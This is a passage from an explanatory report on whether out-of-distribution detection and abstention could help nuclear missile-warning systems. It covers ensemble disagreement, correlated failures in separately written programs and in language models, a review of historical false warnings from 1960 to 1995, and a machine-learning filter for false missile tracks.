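In the middle row, the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Each member is nearly certain, so its own entropy is only 0.056, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.637. Mutual information is also high when only one member disagrees. If four members of a group of five assign a probability of 0.99 and the fifth assigns 0.01, it is about 0.45.

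In the top row, disagreement is zero even if the object is a forest fire and every member is wrong. It is also zero in the bottom row, where no member can identify the object and each gives a probability of 0.5. Chow's rule would normally refer that track, but a system that checked only disagreement would not. A warning system would therefore need to check both probability and disagreement.

Another measure of disagreement compares only each member's preferred label, so it is zero whenever all members choose the same one, however much their probabilities differ. In tests on networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, but cautioned that this result may depend on the test.

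Ensembles can detect unfamiliar inputs only if their members give similar answers on familiar inputs and different ones elsewhere, and nothing in the method ensures this. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that ensemble disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) traces the disagreement to the random starting points alone. Nothing in training required the network in the previous section that confused dogs with cats to learn the difference, and the same would be true of four more networks trained on the same data.

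### How well ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles of ten networks on photographs with 80 combinations of distortion type and strength, such as heavy blur. As the distortion increased, the ensembles remained more accurate than the other methods, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Ensembles of five networks provided most of the benefit. But the photographs still showed familiar objects, so they were more like images from an ageing sensor than images of a new missile. When the team trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them images of other things, most of the methods gave confident answers.

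*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, a 2022 paper, asked whether one larger network could do as well. Ovadia and colleagues had already tried doubling the number of filters, the parts of a network that pick out visual patterns, and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. Adding filters is only one way to enlarge a network, so their result doesn't settle the question. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review, still calls ensembles the "de facto gold standard" but adds that their advantage shrinks once engineers properly calibrate the individual members.

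Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that epistemic uncertainty falls as training data accumulate, because fewer models remain consistent with the data. With unlimited familiar data it would fall to zero, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They trained a classifier to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, using increasing amounts of data, and estimated its epistemic uncertainty. With more data, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did little better than a method that ignored epistemic uncertainty. If the same happened in missile warning, training on more launches of known missiles would improve the classifier but make it less likely to flag a new type.

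This experiment used one network's features and a mathematical approximation of the uncertainty in its last layer. Li and colleagues apply the conclusion to deep ensembles too, although this experiment didn't test one. Whole networks with different starting points can settle on different solutions, so their disagreement might shrink more slowly.

Recent tests of actual ensembles have had mixed results:

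- *probly* (2026) used a standard network trained on ImageNet. Ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, though not at deciding which familiar images to answer.
- *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on the records of intensive-care patients and treated newborns as unfamiliar. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the highest softmax probability.
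- In one comparison in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the ensemble ranked eleventh at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.81, but first at choosing which new examples were worth labelling.

Ensembles did best in a test on simulated fluid flows until the researchers added a second stage. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) first used six networks that compress a flow into a short code, then added networks that predict how the code will change. The table gives the AUROC for the ensemble and for a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

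| Unfamiliar input | Ensemble, one stage | Ensemble, two stages | Gaussian process, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant part of the same flow | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Different kind of flow | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The ensemble probably did worse with two stages because all the second-stage networks were trained with the same first-stage network, so they were mismatched with the other five first-stage networks. Ebert and colleagues expect that training each pair together would help. They also adjusted the Gaussian process to separate the familiar and unfamiliar data in this study, which makes its perfect scores less impressive. A missile warning system also has several stages, often from different contractors. Engineers would have to test the disagreement score on the whole chain, because a good result at one stage may not carry over to the next.

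### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers tried a similar idea with ordinary software long before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a missile-defence task from an aerospace company. Each program received simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the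 work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

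About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Although the programmers had worked independently, their questionnaire answers named similar parts of the task as the hardest. Independently developed classifiers may likewise have the same difficulties with an unfamiliar missile.

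The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual, classroom-style development process. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said that a UCLA study had found very few identical ones. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence at all. A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had tested independence on 20 programs developed by a process much like UCLA's, and according to Knight and Leveson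 it confirmed their result.

They concluded that voting made the system more reliable, but much less so than the theory of independent failures predicted. They never claimed that voting was useless, though some critics read them that way. In their experiment, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed in 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases.

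In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. At least two of the 48 programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Changing the programming language or the AI system often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

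### Shared data and different physics

A common-cause failure occurs when a single fault or event defeats several parts that are supposed to back each other up. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows how much such links matter:

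chance that both are wrong = p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2))

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the earlier example, the satellites and the radars each wrongly indicated an attack on one day in 1,000. The table shows how often both would do so on the same day.

| Correlation, ρ | Both wrong |
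|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 day in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 day in 9,900 |
| 0.3 | 1 day in 3,300 |

If two models each raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and their false alarms are independent, both will raise one on the same day about once in a million days, or more than 2,700 years. A correlation of 0.01 makes a joint false alarm 11 times more likely, and a warning centre couldn't keep records for long enough to rule out such a small correlation. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence in software at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it.

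There is a physical reason to expect infrared satellites and radars to make different mistakes, since light that fools a satellite produces no radar echo. No similar reason applies to two networks trained on the same data. The next table compares an ensemble that uses only satellite data with a pair of classifiers, one for satellite data and one for radar data.

| Cause of error | Five networks using the same satellite data | Separate satellite and radar classifiers |
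|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that looks like a plume | Can mislead all five | Misleads only the satellite classifier |
| Satellite fault | Affects all five | Affects only the satellite classifier |
| New missile that intelligence analysts did not foresee | Missing from the training data of all five | Missing from the training data of both |
| False data inserted where the feeds meet | Can reach all five | Can reach both |
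| Unlucky starting point in training | Usually affects one | Usually affects one |

An ensemble mainly protects against the last of these causes. Using different kinds of sensor protects against the first two as well, though radar has its own sources of error. Neither approach deals with a gap in the intelligence used to build both simulators, or with false data that enter after the sensors. Designers can reduce these risks by having separate teams build the simulators and by keeping the feeds separate for as long as possible. A test could then measure ρ on missile types that both teams left out of training.

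A disagreement is also more useful when there is a safe way to respond to it. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which runs two programs to control its slats and flaps. If the programs disagree, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely. On the Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. In missile warning, no automatic response to a disputed track is safe. The crew can use disagreements to choose which tracks to check, but only if they have time to check them.

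### Agreement between language models

Language models could help summarise intelligence during a crisis. A model can give different answers when asked the same question several times, and engineers often treat agreement between these answers as a sign that they are correct. This check is convenient because it requires no access to the model's inner workings.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of each of five language models on 22,267 factual questions. The base version had learned only to predict text, and the other had further training to follow instructions. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the instruction-trained models gave between 560 and 2,061. When the team asked each model its confidently wrong questions ten more times, 68.4% of the instruction-trained models' errors kept coming back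 unchanged, so comparing a model's repeated answers would not have revealed them.

The team also tested semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models but only 0.51 for the instruction-trained ones, which is almost the same as guessing. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

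*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question, including graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure was 28% for a smaller version prompted to reason step by step. Agreement was still positively correlated with accuracy in all 12 of the main comparisons. Newer models get far more of these questions right, but the few errors they still make could be just as consistent.

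Asking a different company's model is a more demanding check, but those models may share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts, which are closer to intelligence estimates. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event will make even good independent forecasters wrong at the same time. But human forecasters face surprises too, so the models' higher correlation suggests that they also share sources of error.

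Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families would help. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true, using simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was small because, as the formula shows, joint errors also depend on each model's own error rate. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a more different one.

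They also devised a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. A warning centre could ask two models whether a missile is heading towards North America and then whether it is heading away. The check misses the error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

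### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

A language model can also abstain by replying that it doesn't know. AbstentionBench tests this with 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) reports that AbstentionBench found persistent failures to abstain in 20 leading models.

Zhu and Pu designed a stricter test, in which the evidence is provably insufficient to identify the cause of a failure. They simulated chains of software components in which one component introduced an error that caused a failure several steps later. They then made pairs of cases with different causes but identical visible records, so a model that names a single cause is guessing, even if it is right. Telling the models to check first whether the evidence supported a single cause reduced these unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6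 percentage points for three of the five leading models tested. The other two still named a single cause every time.

The models were much better at detecting a failure than at finding where it began. When the records left out most of the details, they detected almost every failure but identified the step where it began in at most 0.5% of cases. With full records, they identified that step in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

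A crew could face the same problem with an odd satellite reading that fits both a sensor fault and a real launch. A language model might correctly report that something unusual had happened, then add a confident but unsupported explanation. Instructing the model to abstain would not reliably prevent this. It would be safer to have ordinary software block any explanation from the model until evidence that could settle the question, such as radar data, has arrived.

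## The historical record of false missile warnings

Warning crews have had to judge strange inputs since the first missile-warning radars went into service. Five false warnings between 1960 and 1995 are publicly documented in enough detail to ask whether an OOD detector trained on earlier data would have flagged them. The answers are guesses, since nobody can rerun the incidents with a detector in place, and they depend on details that laboratory tests leave out, such as which of several data feeds the detector examines.

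### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes that looked like missiles but came from the moon rising over Norway. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that NORAD received signals that a massive Soviet attack was under way, with a certainty of 99.9%. NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

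A radar echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon and about 0.03 seconds from a missile 5,000 kilometres away. But a radar that sends out many pulses a second can mistake the late echo of one pulse for the prompt echo of another, which probably explains why the moon seemed to be within missile range.

The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, covers the incident briefly in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). It says that people quickly understood the report to be false, but does not say how many minutes this took. They had at least one good reason to doubt the report, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. A detector that examined only radar echoes could not have used that fact.

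The moon crosses the sky far more slowly than a missile, so a detector trained on tracks of missiles, aircraft and satellites would probably have flagged it. However, the radar was new and had recorded few tracks, so the same detector might have raised needless flags all day. The 99.9% figure presumably came from a calculation that left out the moon as a possible source of echoes. Under Chow's rule, if either kind of error is counted as 1,000 times as bad as a referral, 99.9% is the minimum confidence at which a machine may report an attack by itself.

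### A simulated attack on live displays, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new warning software by simulating a world war with hundreds of artificial launch messages. According to the U.S. Space Force, the simulation was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Instead, it appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America.

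Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally.

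Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data were live for three. The earlier schedule for a missile attack gives crews only until minute four to report their confidence. Eight minutes is more than half the flight time of a submarine missile that arrives in 15.

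Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in the meantime, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces were put on higher alert. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's account dates from much closer to the event, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

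According to the National Security Archive, software already running a test on NORAD's computers somehow sent its output to the regular display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this story, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier requested a separate computer for testing, but the request was denied for lack of funds.

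A detector trained on simulated attacks would probably have accepted these data unless it could compare the feeds. NORAD's display was full of missiles while the sensor displays were empty, a combination that was probably rare or unknown in earlier data. A simple rule could have caught this without machine learning, by holding back a warning whenever NORAD's display showed missiles and the sensor displays showed none. The rule would fail if the test data entered before the feeds separated.

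Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Yet test data passed as real on two consecutive days the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, the computer of a radar not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. On the second, someone set a switch in Australia to the wrong position during a test. Staff recognised both errors at once because they knew that tests were in progress. For the second test, they had 72 hours' notice and an open telephone line to all the users.

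### Random twos, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The first incident, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second, on 3 June, was much more serious. Most of this timetable comes from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), in which Brown described the second incident to Carter.

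| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles attributed to the northern warning radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| Some minutes later | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
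| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The data reached NORAD by a different route, so its own display never showed any missiles and its staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving. They reported that there was no attack, since neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the June incidents for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts had received different numbers. The long conference that followed served mainly to make sure everyone knew this. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no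 threat.

A detector would have flagged this incident more easily than the others. A count of 200 missiles is believable on its own, but the sequence of counts was not. Less than half an hour after the first false alarm, the Pentagon's display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed, although such missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive. The counts also contained only zeros and twos, which is true of just one in 625 four-digit numbers, including those with leading zeros such as 0200. However, nobody would have thought to check for twos before the chip failed.

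A simple consistency check would have been better than either test. Software could compare each outgoing message with the data used to write it and block the message if they differed. But NORAD's first software fix failed. After 3 June, engineers installed a program to interrupt false messages from this fault. Three days later, while they were trying to reproduce the error, SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD reported "no confidence" at once, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

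Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts even after crews had recognised the data as false. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if it had followed a burst of stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Even a detector that correctly flagged every message with a two in it would have kept crews busy looking for the fault, and they would have been distracted if an attack had come in those minutes.

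A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may also belong to this incident. His military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places the story in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the numbers better, because SAC's display that night showed 200 submarine missiles and 2,020 others.

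### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. The computers rated the warning as reliable after 30 layers of checks. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to decide whether to tell his superiors that the attack was real. He judged the warning to be false, though he was not certain, and no missiles arrived.

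Petrov later gave several reasons:

- He had been taught that a US attack would involve a huge number of missiles, so five made no sense.
- Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- The warning had passed the 30 layers of checks too quickly.
- Ground radars had found nothing to confirm it.

Petrov's first reason, that the attack looked strange and so was probably false, was right in this case but would be dangerous as a general rule. If an enemy had opened with a few missiles aimed at command centres, the attack would have looked equally strange, and he would have dismissed it by the same reasoning. His second reason, that the system was new and had known faults, resembles a low starting probability in Bayes' rule, because such a system produces more false warnings for every real one.

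The lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because Soviet radars could not see over the horizon and would have found nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. It became informative only near the time when missiles should have come into view. Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and that colleagues with purely military training would have reported a launch.

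Specialists disagree about how close this came to war. Bruce Blair believed that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, points out that Petrov's command centre had at least three more layers of assessment above it. He also argues that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching.

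Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds while the satellite, the sun and the missile fields were in a rare alignment. The alarm came a few days after the autumn equinox, and the input was unfamiliar in the sense that a new system would have had few earlier examples of such an alignment. But the software had already compared the light with the expected signature of a missile plume and accepted it. An out-of-distribution detector that used the same measurements might have accepted it too, just as the network in the laboratory test gave dogs the features of cats.

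A detector that also received the sun's angle might have flagged the event. But engineers would have supplied that angle only if they suspected that sunlight could cause errors, and then they could have written a rule for it. Any claim that a detector would have caught a past error has the same problem, because the right measurements are easy to choose once the cause is known.

### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

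On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the news had not reached Russian radar crews. The rocket resembled a Trident, a US submarine-launched missile. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that on Russian radars it looked like the start of an attack, and that President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his nuclear command system. Russian officers determined within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

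Unlike the other four false warnings, this one involved a real rocket, which the radars tracked correctly. The rocket was unfamiliar but resembled a known missile, which makes it a near-OOD case, the kind that detectors handle worst. A detector trained on Trident tests might well have accepted it as a Trident. Even if the detector had flagged the rocket as unusual, the crew would still have needed to know that it was harmless, and that information was in Norway's announcement.

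US crews had comparable cases. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches from there were not unusual, but that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A plume classifier would not have flagged that missile as unusual, because its type and launch site were familiar, so a detector would have had to examine its path as well.

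In October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Colonel Odom received a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A good detector might have flagged the harmless rocket body as unusual, but at that range a crew would have had very little time to act on the flag.

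### Would a detector have helped?

The table sorts the five main incidents by the four cases described earlier. The 1980 fault was in communications equipment, but it belongs with the sensor faults because it garbled the data in a similar way.

| Incident | Case | Unlike earlier data? | Likely to be flagged? | Evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, moon | Strange harmless event | Yes | Probably | Khrushchev was in New York |
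| 1979, test data | False data that look familiar | Not if earlier data include simulations | No, unless the detector compares feeds | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 1980, faulty chip | Sensor fault | Yes, in the sequence of counts | Probably, though a simple check would do | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts received different numbers |
| 1983, sunlight | Strange harmless event | Yes in its cause, perhaps not in the measurements | Uncertain | Too few missiles, and no radar confirmation |
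| 1995, research rocket | Strange harmless event | Partly, but close to a known missile | Uncertain | The rocket was heading away from Russia |
| None | Strange real attack | Not known | Not known | Not known |

In 1979 and 1980, crews found the error by comparing the warning with data that had reached them by another route. An out-of-distribution detector might have prompted them to check sooner, but in 1979 they noticed contradictions within a minute without one. A detector could have made a bigger difference in 1983, when the only immediate evidence came from one kind of sensor and the computers rated the warning as reliable. If the display had also shown that the reading was unlike earlier launches, Petrov would have had a better reason to doubt it than the number of missiles reported. However, 1983 is also one of the incidents where it is hardest to tell whether a detector would have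 flagged the reading.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied these incidents, argues that the false alerts might have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. When crews compared the alerts with other sensors, they would have seen real launches and had to work out that these did not match the ones on the screen. Sagan also thinks that officers would have been jumpier during a political crisis.

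### How engineers repaired the flaws

Most of the repairs removed the cause of a particular error. After 1979, the Air Force built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that this type of false alarm should not happen again. The Soviet Union dealt with the sunlight problem by checking its satellites against another in geostationary orbit, which views the same area from a different angle. The obvious remedy for the Norwegian rocket was to make sure that launch announcements reached the radar crews, and for the moon it was to have the software allow for the moon's position. None of these repairs is a form of abstention, and they leave the system as likely as before to misjudge the next unknown event.

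The repairs of 1980 came closer to abstention because new rules sent a doubtful warning to a person before anyone acted on it. NORAD got a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and its commander had to release every outgoing warning. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's warning with data from the sensors under most conditions. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, describes a similar rule, under which SAC would wait for NORAD to report enough confidence or for direct sensor data. Engineers also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and added a check that detects changes to a message on its way.

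The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open between them. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), staff could use it to override false indications from the computers. The line is perhaps the best precedent for a flag, since it let people at one post immediately tell another post that its screen was wrong.

Waiting can be risky, however. SAC had alerted its crews early because bombers on the ground might have only a few minutes to escape, and Hart and Goldwater called the decision to start engines prudent. Starting the engines let the crews prepare for an attack without deciding whether the warning was true, and they could reverse it within minutes. A flag could trigger the same kind of response. But the other side may notice such preparations. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see a US alert on their warning systems and respond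 with an alert of their own, and an official would not rule it out.

GAO accepted that some false warnings would continue because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Four years later, GAO testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had dealt with the known problems but false events had not stopped. An OOD detector is attractive because it does not need a separate repair for each new exception.

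### How much five incidents can prove

Five incidents are too few to estimate reliably what share of false warnings a detector would flag. If it would have flagged three of the five, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, even if they were a random sample of all false warnings. The sample is far from random, because the public learned mainly about incidents that woke officials, led to aircraft being launched or appeared in someone's memoirs.

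The record is also incomplete. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false data from equipment faults before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such faults occurred two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the alert of 28 May 1980 until 2012, when the National Security Archive published a document about it. Soviet false alarms are even less well documented. The 1983 alarm became widely known only in the 1990s, and much of the story depends on Petrov's memory. Surviving accounts describe what appeared on screens but rarely include the raw sensor data that researchers would need to test a real detector.

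Hindsight makes detectors look better than they would have been. Because the cause of each incident is now known, we can easily imagine a detector with the right measurements and a suitable threshold. But that detector would also have processed every ordinary launch, reflection and equipment change in those years, and nobody knows how many needless flags it would have raised. If it had raised dozens a week, Petrov might have ignored the one raised during the 1983 false alarm.

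Finally, all five incidents were false alarms. They can suggest how a detector might have exposed a false report of attack, but they include no real nuclear attack that a crew doubted because it looked strange. A detector that made crews more sceptical would therefore have looked helpful in every case, even if it would have caused them to dismiss a real attack.

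## Automated warning and air-defence systems in service

None of the false warnings between 1960 and 1995 involved machine learning. Newer systems give some idea of what happens when software sorts the inputs before people see them, or acts without waiting for a person. None of the systems described here is publicly known to include an OOD detector, but each has received, or will receive, inputs its designers did not expect.

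### A filter for false missile tracks

The closest public example in US missile warning is the Northrop Grumman filter mentioned earlier, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, gives the figures behind it. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and for every real event there are some 1,200 false alarms. These are false tracks that crews normally dismiss, and not reports of attack. (The figures are hard to square with the six to twenty missiles that Hayes says crews see in a quiet shift, so the two sources probably count different things.)

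The Space Force expects the number of tracks to grow as it adds satellites. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks.

The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and judges in real time whether the event is real. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a single real event. That is an impressive result, but the published summary leaves out three things that matter:

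- It does not give the number of real tracks, so nobody outside can tell how small a rate of lost missiles the study could have detected.
- It does not explain how the team divided the data. As with Zhou and Wang's random splits, a random division of the tracks would show little about new types of missile.
- It does not say whether the team chose the threshold before or after seeing the results. A threshold chosen afterwards to lose no real events will lose none in that study, whatever it does later.

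Accounts differ on how the filter treats doubtful tracks. Sodders says it is meant to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which implies that it hides some tracks. Stengel says a track that doesn't seem like a real missile still goes to the operator, who makes the decision. But a filter that hid nothing would save the crew little work. Both accounts could be true if the filter hides the tracks that are almost certainly false, marks the doubtful ones and passes on the rest. That would be a version of Chow's rule that uses only the lower limit.

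Such a filter would refer low-confidence tracks, which are not always the unfamiliar ones. Stengel says the system relies on profiles of proven characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. When a country modifies a weapon or builds a new one, Northrop has to add it to the training data "so that the system knows about it". Until then, the filter has only two labels for the new missile. If the missile flies lower or slower than the known ones, "false" may be the closer match, and the crew may never see the track.

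Northrop could reduce this risk by having the filter hide only tracks that closely resemble a known kind of false track, and show everything else. The crew would then have to look at a few more tracks because the filter abstained on them, and the filter would probably remove fewer than 80% of the false ones. Anita McCorvey, who proposed the project, wants to leave operators with nothing to do but "make the final decision", but they can't make that decision about a track the filter has wrongly hidden.

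It is not clear whether the filter entered service in 2025 as planned. Sodders reported that the Space Force would accept it by the second quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected it to start running that year at the Space-Based Infrared System's ground stations. There seems to be no public announcement that either happened. The Space Force did accept other missile-warning equipment in 2025 under a separate programme, including the mobile ground stations described in Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*. In November 2026 Agahi still described the filter as software that Northrop had been developing in 2024 and that could help "if successful".

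### New ground software and a five-second limit

The FORGE ground system, by contrast, is known to be in use. According to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the hardware in April 2024, and a second delivery, accepted on 23 September 2025, added the software that processes the satellites' data. The command promises greater speed, accuracy and automation, but its announcement does not mention machine learning or the track filter. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, says the Space Force buys FORGE in pieces, through competitions between prototypes, instead of ordering the whole system from one company.

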